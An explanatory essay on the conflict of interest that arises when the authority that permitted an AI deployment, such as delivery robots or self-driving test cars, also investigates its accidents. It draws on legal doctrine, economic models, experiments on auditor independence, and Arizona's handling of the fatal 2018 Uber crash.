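# Conflicts of interest when the authority that permitted an AI deployment investigates its failures

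## How one authority comes to permit an AI system and investigate its failures

Companies often need a government body's consent before they can run driverless taxis, delivery robots and some other AI systems in public. The consent may be a licence, a waiver, or an exemption, which is formal permission to operate a product that does not meet an existing safety standard. The body that gives it is the permitting authority. If the system later injures someone, the same authority often has to find out why, because it wrote the permit's conditions, receives the company's reports, and can suspend the permit. Its findings then reflect on its own decision to grant the permit as well as on the company. This is a conflict of interest, because the authority owes the public an impartial judgment but has a stake in the result. An official with a conflict may still judge fairly, but outsiders cannot easily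 tell whether they have.

In an invented case, a mid-sized city wants technology jobs, and its economic development office spends a year trying to attract a maker of pavement delivery robots. Nobody else at city hall knows much about robots, so the office also writes the permit. It allows forty robots to operate at walking pace, only in daylight, with one remote supervisor for every ten. Four months later a robot turns across a woman's path, and she falls and breaks her hip. The council wants an explanation. Outside the company, only the office has copies of the robot's logs and staff who can read them, so it writes the report.

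### What an inquiry can ask

The office could put three questions to the evidence.

1. Did the system fail? Perhaps the robot's camera missed the woman, or its software took her for a lamp post.
2. Did the operator break its conditions? Perhaps the supervisor on duty was watching fifteen robots.
3. Was the permission itself a mistake? Perhaps one supervisor for ten robots was never enough, or the office should have demanded tests around people who walk slowly.

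An honest office can find the camera fault and the overstretched supervisor, publish both findings, fine the company and order a software fix, but never examine the ratio of supervisors to robots. A reader who checks its report line by line will find no false statement, because the flaw is in the office's choice of what to examine.

The office's conflict of interest is strongest when it examines its own decision to grant the permit, because an unfavorable finding would reflect badly on the people writing it. Its interests are mixed when it examines the robot and the company. Blaming the company clears the permit decision, but it also embarrasses the people who recruited the company.

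*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how investigators in aviation, rail and healthcare ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. Asking why can lead them to the decision to permit the system, if they trace the causes that far. The widely used Swiss cheese model of accidents treats safety as a stack of imperfect defences, from front-line staff up to regulators, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A lax permit is a hole near the top of the stack. But investigations within a single organisation typically don't look beyond it, as Winfield and colleagues note, while national investigators can consider regulatory factors.

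The paper's worked example shows that an inquiry can look complete without examining how the system was approved. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her flat, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators trace the failure to a lost wireless connection and to sensors that repeated disinfecting had almost certainly damaged. They make six recommendations, all about the robot, the home's communications hub or the cleaning. None concerns whoever approved the robot for use in such a home. The scenario includes no approving body, so the omission isn't a flaw in the paper, but the same recommendations would have seemed just as complete if it had included one.

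### Where the conflict comes from

The development office in the invented city exists to bring in employers. It has a promotional mandate, which is a duty to attract or grow the industry it also oversees. The mayor judges the office by the employers it brings in, so a finding that drives the robot company away counts against it. A promotional mandate can exist without a statute. In April 2025 the US transportation secretary announced a framework for automated vehicles whose principles include safety, innovation and commercial deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The secretary's department also contains the federal vehicle-safety regulator.

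Self-review means judging the results of one's own decision, and it can happen even when an authority has no enthusiasm for the industry. If the permit had come from a public works department whose engineers disliked the robots and signed reluctantly, those engineers would still have to ask whether they had made a mistake, perhaps while the injured woman's lawyer waited for the answer.

Individual investigators can have personal ties to the robot company. The analyst who reads the logs may have worked there, hope to work there next, or own its shares. Rules about these ties tend to be specific. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives an example in *Updating Government Auditing Standards*: an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit that programme. For special inquiries into air accidents, the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11*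 bars the public members from having a financial interest in an aviation business involved in the crash. But such ties are hard to avoid altogether. The legal scholar Vermeule (2012) observes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that agencies often employ people close to the industries they regulate, because in a complex field those people have the knowledge.

These conflicts of interest call for different remedies. Recusal, the withdrawal of a person or office from a case because of a conflict of interest, works well enough for the analyst with shares because a colleague can take over the file. It does little about self-review when the whole office made the decision, since the colleague answers to the same head. Taking the recruiting job away from the office would end its promotional mandate but not the self-review. Structural separation goes further by placing promotion, permission and investigation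 in different bodies with different heads and budgets.

### Who investigates, and for what purpose

Several bodies share these jobs on American roads. Traditionally, the federal government has regulated vehicle design, states have handled licensing, and states and cities have regulated how vehicles operate (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*). An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, at least under set conditions. It blurs that division because the vehicle is now also the driver.

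A state's department of motor vehicles licenses drivers and, in states such as California, issues the permits companies need for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards, can grant exemptions from them, investigates defects and can require recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates but does not regulate. By its own account, it determines the probable causes of accidents and issues recommendations to prevent more of them. The transport research magazine TR News pointed out that the NTSB has no power over the industry, so it depends on its reputation for accuracy and on the good sense of its recommendations.

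Four kinds of inquiry can follow a crash.

| Inquiry | What it asks | How it can end | Who runs it on US roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What caused this, and how can we prevent a repeat? | Recommendations, without blame | NTSB |
| Enforcement investigation | Did the company break a rule or field a defective vehicle? | Penalty, recall or suspension | NHTSA, state motor vehicle departments |
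| Criminal investigation | Did someone commit a crime? | Prosecution | Police and prosecutors |
| Review of the regulator | Did the authority do its own job properly? | Criticism, recommendations, new law | NTSB, GAO, legislative committees |

The type of investigation largely determines whether anyone examines the permission. An enforcement investigation checks whether the company followed the rules. If the city allowed one supervisor for every ten robots and the company provided that, the company complied, even if the ratio was unwise. A criminal investigation looks for a culprit, and the person closest to the failure may not be the right one. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure that was only partly in their control. They also doubt that a police traffic unit could find the cause of a fault in a car's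 driving software.

Safety investigators, by contrast, keep their work apart from blame and liability so that witnesses will talk. In aviation, information from a major accident investigation may be used only for safety purposes and not, for instance, in a lawsuit. The NTSB's *Safety Advocacy* page lists the agency's tasks, which include evaluating how well other government bodies' accident-prevention programmes work, so one NTSB report can be both a safety investigation and a review of the regulator. Congress can also start a review, as it did when it ordered the GAO to examine the transportation department's ability to deal with automated vehicles.

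Under the U.S. Code, an NTSB investigation does not limit another agency's authority to investigate the same accident, and the agencies must share what they learn. But the NTSB investigates automated-vehicle crashes at its discretion, the Congressional Research Service notes, so the enforcement investigation may be the only one. Outside transport, there may be no independent investigator. Winfield and colleagues could not name an accident investigation branch for care robots or robot toys in Britain, and concluded that existing regulators, such as the one for health and social care in England, would need to create such branches. This would supply the missing expertise but also put the investigators inside the regulator.

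### The rule against judging one's own cause

Lawyers have an old maxim for such arrangements, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule traces it to the Roman emperor Justinian's code and, in English law, to Bonham's Case of 1610. In that case, a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison doctors who practised without a licence, and Chief Justice Coke objected that its officers were "judges, ministers, and parties" at once.

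Modern government constantly departs from the maxim, since many agencies write rules, investigate breaches and then rule on the cases they have brought. Vermeule calls this perhaps the largest compromise of the principle in public law, and gives several reasons why lawmakers might accept it. Sometimes no neutral body exists, and moving the decision only swaps one bias for another. James Landis, who defended the American agencies of the 1930s, argued that the courts were the biased alternative because judges brought the opinions of an earlier generation. Neutral judges also cost money, which is why players at local tennis tournaments call their own lines until the final rounds. For agencies, the most important reason is that the people with a stake in a decision often know the most about it. In Vermeule's view, anyone who objects that an arrangement breaks the maxim must also ask whether the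 conflict is avoidable, and then whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

The city needs its robot specialists' expertise to read the logs, but not to judge their own permit, because someone else can do that and question them as witnesses. Winfield and colleagues propose something similar for manufacturers, with one of the company's senior engineers on the investigating team and an independent investigator in charge.

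American courts have mostly sided with the agencies. In the Supreme Court case *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because it thought the board could not fairly rule on charges from its own investigation. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that when one body both investigates and rules on a case, this does not, "without more", violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A challenger must overcome a presumption that officials are honest.

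The justices called the issue substantial and noted that Congress had dealt with it in several ways. Congress's general rule, in the Administrative Procedure Act, separates people more than institutions. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, but the agency's heads are exempt, and the rule does not cover decisions on initial licences. Courts have made a similar distinction. Before *Withrow*, lower courts had found violations where a commissioner had earlier worked on an investigation of the same matter. A more recent ruling, summarised by the law firm Severson, forbids California's motor vehicle department to use one hearing officer as both advocate and judge in drink-driving cases, although the department may perform both roles.

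None of this quite applies to the robot permit. Larkin feared that the board was too ready to find against him, whereas the woman with the broken hip worries that an office will be too ready to find nothing wrong with its own work. Due process gives her little power over an inquiry into somebody else's robot. The nearest precedent in the *Withrow* opinion is a 1962 case about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had blamed a crash on pilot error and then heard the pilot's appeal against suspension. An appeals court allowed the Board to do both, but the complaint there was that the Board had already made up its mind about the pilot, and the Board's own earlier decisions were not at issue.

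The U.S. Supreme Court still allows a challenger to succeed by showing that, "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", the combined role carries too great a risk of bias. This is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence of how people judge their own decisions.

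## What theory predicts and experiments find about judging one's own decision

For decades, economists who modelled regulators relied on two assumptions about officials' motives. William Niskanen assumed that officials pursue bigger budgets or an easier life. George Stigler assumed that they sell their decisions to the highest bidder, usually the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, objects that neither assumption fits surveys of public employees, who consistently say they find it rewarding to do a good job and be seen to do one. One British health service manager told an interviewer that after nearly 20 years in the job they had no intention of making a mistake that someone could criticise.

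The staff of the invented city's development office could easily be people like that. They take no bribes and do not want anyone to break a hip. Several models show how an inquiry by such people can still go wrong.

### Goals that are hard to measure

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of an agent with several tasks. In it, a principal, such as an employer, delegates the tasks and rewards the agent according to some measure of the results. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) applies the model to US federal agencies, with Congress as the main principal.

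Suppose the development office divides its hours between recruiting companies and checking its own permits. The mayor rewards it for measured success at each, with praise and budget if not cash. Time spent on one task is unavailable for the other, so economists call the tasks substitutes. If recruiting earns more reward per hour, the office has a reason to spend every hour on it.

The mayor could raise the reward for checking until it equals the reward for recruiting, but the mayor can't measure checking well. New jobs are easy to count, whereas a careless permit usually goes unnoticed because most never lead to an injury. A large reward for a badly measured task would depend mostly on luck. If the mayor keeps the strong reward for recruiting, checking suffers, so the mayor might instead reward neither task strongly. The model thus helps explain why so many employers pay a flat salary.

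Checking can also make recruiting harder, since a published finding that the city issues careless permits would worry the next company. In Biber's account, agencies underperform most on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with easily measured ones. This can happen without capture or laziness, even when the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, if Congress cannot be sure the agency shares its goals and has to rely on measurements.

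Biber also warns that the model came from private firms and fits government loosely. Civil service rules limit how much an official's pay can vary, and legislators who want to punish an agency must spend time on hearings or budget fights. The pressure therefore probably falls more on an agency's head than on the analyst reading the logs.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) reaches a similar result in a model without explicit rewards. Officials in the model work hard because good results persuade outsiders that they are talented. Multiple missions weaken that incentive, so officials who specialise have stronger incentives. The effect is worse when outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing. If nobody knows whether the development office was trying to attract robots or to keep pavements safe, outsiders can learn little from four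 quiet months about how good its staff are at either.

Biber thinks splitting agencies is often not feasible, despite this apparent argument for it, because their goals are too entangled. For example, it would be hard for one agency to manage a forest's timber while another manages its wildlife. A second agency can instead comment on the first one's decisions or have the power to block them, although giving it more power brings more litigation and other drawbacks. An accident inquiry seems easier to separate than forest management because it starts after the permit decision has been made.

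### Regulators with a reputation to protect

In Leaver's model, a regulator sets the electricity price for a utility whose costs are either high or low. Only the utility knows which, but the regulator receives a private hint, which is more accurate if the regulator is able. The regulator then sets either a tough price, which is right when costs are low, or a generous one, which is right when they are high. The regulator wants to choose the right price but also cares what professional peers and future employers think of their ability.

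Before the decision, the utility makes it known that it will publicise any price that turns out to be wrongly tough and otherwise keep quiet, which Leaver calls squawking. An able regulator has little to fear from this. A less able one risks public embarrassment by being tough, while a wrongly generous decision will never come to light, so it has a reason to be generous whatever the hint suggests. But if less able regulators were always generous, observers would treat any tough decision as proof of ability, which would make toughness attractive again. They therefore mix tough and generous decisions, and society gets too many generous ones.

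Leaver tested the idea on US state utility commissions. If commissioners fear for their reputations, longer terms of office should make them more willing to review prices when costs are falling, which is when a review would hurt the utility. If utilities capture commissioners, longer terms should make such reviews rarer, because a firm finds it cheaper to bribe someone who will stay in office longer. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review where operating costs were lowest, and no change where they were highest. An extra year was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for an average household. Leaver (2009), the published version, likewise rejects the capture hypothesis. The test supports the idea that officials avoid embarrassment, but the commissioners were reviewing prices, not investigating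 accidents.

A company has good reason to complain if the conditions of its robot permit are too strict, but not if they are too lax. After an injury, a lax permit may come to light even if the company says nothing, and whoever writes the accident report has a good deal of control over whether it does. An independent investigator would expose the mistakenly lax permits that companies don't complain about. But officials who feared the investigator more than the company might start writing permits that were too strict.

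Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a similar motive in bank regulators in 1993. In their model, a regulator monitors how much risk a bank takes and decides when to close it. Outsiders judge the monitoring by what happens to the bank, so a closure embarrasses the regulator. A regulator who wants to avoid that embarrassment closes weak banks later than would be best for society, and the banks respond by taking more risk. In a permit scheme, the equivalent would be a company that took less care because it expected a lenient inquiry.

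Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, defend some of this leniency. In their model, when a regulator closes one bank, depositors lose confidence in the regulator's ability to screen banks and withdraw money from others it approved, even those with no connection to the closed bank. The regulator can prevent this by secretly keeping the weak bank open. Morrison and White contrast Northern Rock, a British bank that suffered a run in 2007 after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency funding, with HBOS and RBS, which received secret help and suffered no run.

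They recommend secrecy only for a regulator with a middling reputation, and only if the regulator uses it for the public's benefit. A regulator with a strong reputation doesn't need secrecy, because the other banks will survive the news. If the regulator's reputation is weak, the public expects cover-ups and hesitates to deposit money at all, so it shouldn't be allowed to keep failures secret. In Boot and Thakor's model, the regulator is selfish, so leniency is never the best policy.

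Part of this applies to AI permits. If the city finds that it approved one company's robots carelessly, residents will reasonably doubt the other robots it approved, which may hurt companies whose robots are safe. But secrecy has less benefit for robots than for banks, because a loss of confidence can itself make a bank fail, whereas it doesn't make a robot more dangerous. Secrecy also leaves pedestrians exposed to any dangers the office chose not to reveal.

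### Splitting the inspector from the investigator

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and information among several regulators who may be self-interested reduces each one's room for private deals with the company. In their model, each regulator knows something different, so none can be sure what a deal is worth.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study a situation closer to the development office's. A firm must be inspected before any accident and investigated after one, and they compare giving both jobs to one monitor with dividing them between two. They cite Canada, which moved air-accident investigation out of its transport department, as an example of dividing them.

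In the model, a firm can take costly care, which makes an accident less likely. The government rewards the firm if no accident happens, but withdraws the reward if an inspector finds that the firm was careless. A firm caught being careless therefore has a reason to bribe the inspector. To prevent bribery, the government must pay inspectors enough for reporting carelessness that the bribe isn't tempting. The better arrangement keeps inspectors honest at the lower cost.

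The answer depends on the assumption that large bribes are harder to pass or hide than small ones, so each extra dollar is worth less to the person who takes it.

1. A careless firm has a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, and its reward for doing so is 8. If the inspector keeps quiet, the firm can expect to keep 4 on average, so it will pay up to 4 for silence.
2. A bribe of size *b* is worth *b* − 0.05*b*² to the inspector.
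3. With one monitor, the firm can pay a steady 4 whatever happens later. That is worth 3.2 to the inspector, so the government must pay at least 3.2 for an honest report.
4. With two monitors, suppose the later investigator examines and solves 40% of accidents. The investigator would also discover the bribe, so the firm can pay only if there is no accident or if the investigation fails. The chance of that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%.
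5. The firm can now afford to pay 5 in those cases, because 80% of 5 is 4. A bribe of 5 is worth 3.75 when it arrives and 3.0 on average. The government can keep the inspector honest for 3.0 instead of 3.2.

The saving disappears if large bribes are no harder to pass than small ones. When there is a saving, Hiriart and colleagues find that the government orders more investigations after accidents if the monitors are separate. With one combined monitor, the government does best to order none. This is partly because, in the model, a firm that has had an accident has nothing left to lose, so investigating it can't make it take more care. An investigation after an accident is useful only when someone other than the inspector runs it, because it can then expose a deal between the firm and the inspector.

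The result assumes that the inspector and the firm expect the later investigator to be honest. If the firm can bribe both monitors, the government has to pay the investigator too, and separation is better only when inspections before accidents are frequent and effective enough. Separation also tends to raise regulatory budgets. Hiriart and colleagues expect it to suit mature industries best, because routine procedures have made monitoring cheap. Delivery robots and driverless cars are not yet mature in that sense. Some earlier economists, including Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, had also warned that several corrupt officials may each demand a bribe.

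These models all deal with collusion, in which an inspector knows that the firm was careless and hides it. They leave out whether the government should have let the firm operate in the first place, so they are of little use for predicting how an honest office would act when it has to explain a bad permit it granted. The reputation models are the better guide to self-review.

### What a conflicted inquiry should look like

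None of these economists modelled an AI permit, and it takes some inference to get from their results to one. If conflicts of interest do distort inquiries into permitted AI systems, they should leave some of these signs:

| Sign | Why a conflict would produce it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about the permission | Checking it is hard to measure, takes time from other goals and can embarrass the office | The permission had nothing to do with the accident, or the law confines the inquiry to the company |
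| Blame placed on the operator | A culprit outside the office explains the accident without casting doubt on its screening | The operator was at fault |
| Delay | Bad news that comes later does less damage to the people who made the decision | The evidence is complicated and the staff are few |
| A sudden, harsh suspension | Once everyone knows about the failure, toughness is a way to look competent and distant from the company | The authority learned of a new danger, or the company had hidden something |

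The table includes both leniency and harshness, so the theory is useful only if it predicts when each will occur. It predicts that the authority will be lenient while only it and the company know about a failure, because leniency keeps the failure hidden. Once a video or news report makes the failure public, leniency can no longer hide it, and the theory predicts that the authority will quickly turn harsh. An authority that acts only for safety reasons would respond to how dangerous the system is, whether or not the public knows about the failure.

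Whom an office blames may also show which conflict of interest is influencing it. An office that wants the robot company to stay in town has a reason to blame the remote supervisor, or even the woman who fell, rather than the company.

Because each sign has an innocent explanation, a single case is rarely conclusive. The most informative cases are accidents that both the permitting authority and an independent body examined. If the authority never mentioned the permission but the independent body faulted it, it is hard to argue that the permission was irrelevant.

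### How much a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a conflicted investigator's report should change a reader's beliefs. The numbers in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accidents involving permitted AI systems, the authority issued the permission carelessly in 300 cases. In the other 700, the permission was sound and the accident had some other cause. An independent investigator finds fault with the permission in 80% of the careless cases and 10% of the sound ones. A conflicted investigator finds fault in 30% of the careless cases and 2% of the sound ones.

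| | Independent investigator | Conflicted investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Careless permissions faulted | 240 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Sound permissions faulted | 70 of 700 | 14 of 700 |
| Clean reports | 690 | 896 |
| Careless permissions among the clean reports | 60 | 210 |
| Chance of carelessness after a clean report | about 9% | about 23% |
| Chance of carelessness after a finding of fault | about 77% | about 87% |

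For the independent investigator's clean reports, the calculation is

P(careless | clean) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%.

Before any report, the chance of carelessness was 30%. A clean report from the independent investigator lowers it to 9%, while one from the conflicted investigator lowers it only to 23%. Someone who reads a conflicted report as if it were independent will therefore underestimate the chance of carelessness by 14 percentage points.

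The conflicted investigator's findings of fault, however, are slightly more convincing than the independent one's. An office that admits its own mistake is acting against its interest, so the evidence was probably strong. The conflict therefore mainly makes exonerations less convincing. The conflicted investigator also misses 210 of 300 careless permissions, while the independent one misses 60, which matters for preventing future accidents.

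The extra credibility of an admission depends on how the conflict works. Suppose officials sometimes fault a sound permit because a predecessor they dislike granted it, so that the office wrongly faults 10% of sound permits, as the independent investigator does. A finding of fault then raises the chance of carelessness to only 56%. A clean report leaves that chance at 25%, as before, so the conflict still makes exonerations less credible.

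A report that never discusses the permission doesn't count as a clean report in this sense. If the office would have left the subject out regardless of the evidence, the omission provides no information and the chance stays at 30%.

### Experiments on people who made the first decision

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Barry Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on responsibility for a failing decision. Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive funding two divisions. Half the students chose which division would get $10 million of research money, and the others read that a predecessor had chosen. They all then saw results for the following years, which Staw had made either good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students whose own choice had failed showed what psychologists call escalation of commitment, giving the division they had chosen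 an average of about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $8–9 million in the other groups.

The finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat it with 365 participants and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed replication by Białek and colleagues and a mixed result from a 2022 study of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, which is roughly what recusal is supposed to achieve.

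Even if the escalation effect were solid, it would be only indirect evidence about inquiries. The students in Staw's experiment decided whether to put more money into a failing division, which is more like renewing a permit than explaining an accident.

Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) tested whether people who have made a bad decision go on to search for information that supports it, which is closer to what happens in an investigation. An often-cited 1987 study had found that they do. The three new experiments, including a direct replication, found no such bias in the search. This is some evidence against the idea that officials automatically avoid examining the permissions they granted. When an office doesn't mention a permission, its incentives and instructions may explain this more than self-deception does. But the experiments tested individuals looking for information about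 their own decisions, whereas an office has to spend money and staff time to produce the information, and somebody senior has to approve that.

David Schoorman's 1988 field study, *Escalation bias in performance appraisals*, compared supervisors' ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring or promoting an employee rated that employee higher if they had agreed with the decision and lower if they had wanted someone else. The effect accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings.

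A 6% share is modest, and Schoorman did not assign supervisors to hiring decisions at random. Supervisors may have been right about the people they favoured, or treated them better afterwards. But the study is closer to self-review than Staw's, since the supervisors were judging how an earlier decision had turned out. It also suggests that an engineer who opposed a robot permit might judge it too harshly, as might the reluctant public works engineers in the earlier example if someone overruled them. Removing everyone who supported a permit from the inquiry could leave it to the people who had argued against it.

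### Auditors who depend on someone

Auditors face a different conflict, because they usually judge somebody else's work but have a reason to please that person. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. Each group's valuations favoured its own client, even when the participants gave private estimates and had an incentive to be accurate.

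A person who knowingly shades a report should stop when money depends on the truth. These participants did not, which suggests that they believed their own biased figures. If officials behave the same way, an oath or a threat of punishment for lying would do little to reduce their bias, because they would not be lying. They could be honest, as the Supreme Court presumed in *Withrow*, and still not be impartial. However, the participants were only playing a role and had no professional reputation at stake.

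Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on real auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept this system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

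Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particulates, about 29% of audits wrongly reported that a factory was within the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Their more honest reports also led the factories they audited to cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

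This is the strongest experimental evidence that independence changes findings, because it comes from a randomised trial with real auditors whose findings could be compared with an independent measurement. But the reform combined several changes, and the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the link between factory and auditor rather than from repeat measurements or pay for accuracy. A government that copied only the independence might get a smaller improvement.

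The trial's results also apply only in part to public agencies. A Gujarat auditor who reported the truth could lose a paying customer, while a city official who criticises a permit loses no fee. The official instead faces pressure from the mayor, colleagues and career concerns. This pressure is probably weaker on any single report, but it may be harder to remove, because random assignment cannot change the development office's history. Repeat checks could also catch false reports in the trial because pollution can be measured, whereas no instrument can check a judgment that one supervisor for ten robots was reasonable.

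### Two examiners at the same bank

US bank supervision allows a comparison between public agencies. States charter many commercial banks, so the state is the permitting authority, and a federal supervisor also oversees them. State and federal examiners take turns examining many of these banks at fixed intervals and rate their health on the same scale. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses this rotation to compare the two sets of ratings. Because the timetable determines who examines a bank and when, differences between state and federal ratings are unlikely to come from differences between the banks.

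Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often when their turn came. Banks also reported worse assets and held more capital relative to their risks under federal examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners, banks failed more often and repaid government assistance less often, so the leniency does not appear to reflect better local knowledge.

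Agarwal and colleagues found that the state agencies gave more weight to the local economy, and that differences in resources explained some of the gap. They found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. These findings fit a promotional mandate better than personal corruption. A city that wants to keep its robot company is in a somewhat similar position to a state that wants its banks to keep lending.

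This study is the closest of these to the question of who should investigate a permitted AI system, because both sets of examiners were public officials applying the same rules to the same bank. However, it cannot isolate the effect of self-review. State examiners worked for the agency that had chartered the bank, but they also differed from federal examiners in budget and local ties. They were also rating the bank's present condition, not judging whether it should have been chartered. None of these researchers randomly assigned accident inquiries to permitting authorities and independent bodies, so the available evidence for that comparison is what happened after particular accidents.

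## Arizona and the fatal Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber had built the car's automated driving system, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Newsday (2023) described hers as the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had recruited Uber to the state and signed the order that let it test there. The police, prosecutors from two counties and the NTSB all examined the crash, so their findings can be used to check what the governor's office told the public about its own rules.

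### How Arizona recruited Uber

Bills on self-driving cars failed in Arizona's legislature in 2012 and 2013, according to slides from the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025). Governor Ducey took office in early 2015 and acted without the legislature. In Executive Order 2015-09, signed that August, he told state agencies to take "any steps necessary" to help companies test and run self-driving vehicles on public roads. The advocacy group SAFE quoted this passage with approval. The order gave the transportation department, which oversaw the state's roads, a mandate to promote self-driving vehicles.

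The order set few requirements for companies. The law firm Snell & Wilmer counted four basic ones, including accident insurance and a licensed driver. Companies did not have to apply for permission or report on their tests, so no official had to decide whether Uber's cars were safe enough. Any mistake in permitting the tests was therefore in the order itself, which the governor had signed.

The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. Its nine members came from the transportation, public safety and insurance departments, the University of Arizona and the governor's office, which supplied the chair. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, which announced the members, linked the committee to the governor's mission of boosting growth and creating jobs. In Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee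 Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*, Kevin Biesty, a member from the transportation department, said the committee was looking for ways to advance the technology and to get rid of any regulation that could get in the way.

The committee met twice. According to *Governor's Office* (2018), a report by the Phoenix television station ABC15, the first meeting, in August 2016, lasted 42 minutes, and nobody kept a written record of the second, two months later. The governor's office replied that the committee had fulfilled its purpose by reviewing the governor's order at one meeting and new federal guidelines at the other. This is a reasonable answer, because the committee, despite its name, was set up to advise on how to advance testing, not to supervise the companies.

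In December 2016, California ordered Uber to stop testing in San Francisco until it had the state's permits. Uber balked, then shut the programme down and trucked the cars to Arizona a day later, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*. Ducey welcomed the company "with open arms and wide open roads", in a statement that GBH quoted. On the day the cars left California, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) cited the absence of special permits as one reason the state was ideal for testing.

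The governor's staff had been helping Uber for some time. ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber* reports that they set up meetings for the company, steered its executives to Phoenix officials when it wanted an airport ban lifted, and got the governor's office to tweet Uber's suggested message about its food delivery service. Uber invited one senior aide to work from its San Francisco offices.

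After the crash, The Guardian reported that the emails showed Ducey had let Uber test in secret. That claim rests largely on an August 2016 message that 12 News, another Phoenix station, published. An Uber executive wrote to Ducey's deputy chief of staff that the company would start testing some self-driving functions that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for the name of "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police for Uber to notify.

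The governor's office called the story completely false. It pointed out that the order allowing such tests was a year old by then, and that a local newspaper had reported four days before the email that self-driving cars were already on Arizona's roads. The office itself had also given the emails to The Guardian. Its argument is stronger on the whole, although the public did not know about that weekend's tests. It is more troubling that Arizona's rules did not require Uber to send the email, and that the governor's staff learned of the tests because an executive chose to mention them.

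### The crash and the suspension

On 1 March 2018, Ducey signed a second order, which set terms for cars with nobody inside. A company had to send the transportation department a written statement that its driverless cars met federal standards and could reach a safe state, for instance by stopping, if the system failed. The NTSB's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that the department had no process for verifying these statements. Uber did not have to send one, because its cars carried a driver.

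The crash happened seventeen days later, at 9:58 p.m. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften the impact, so it relied on Vasquez to act. She had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

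Uber had removed some safeguards before that night. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber deactivated during tests. In the autumn of 2017 the company had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

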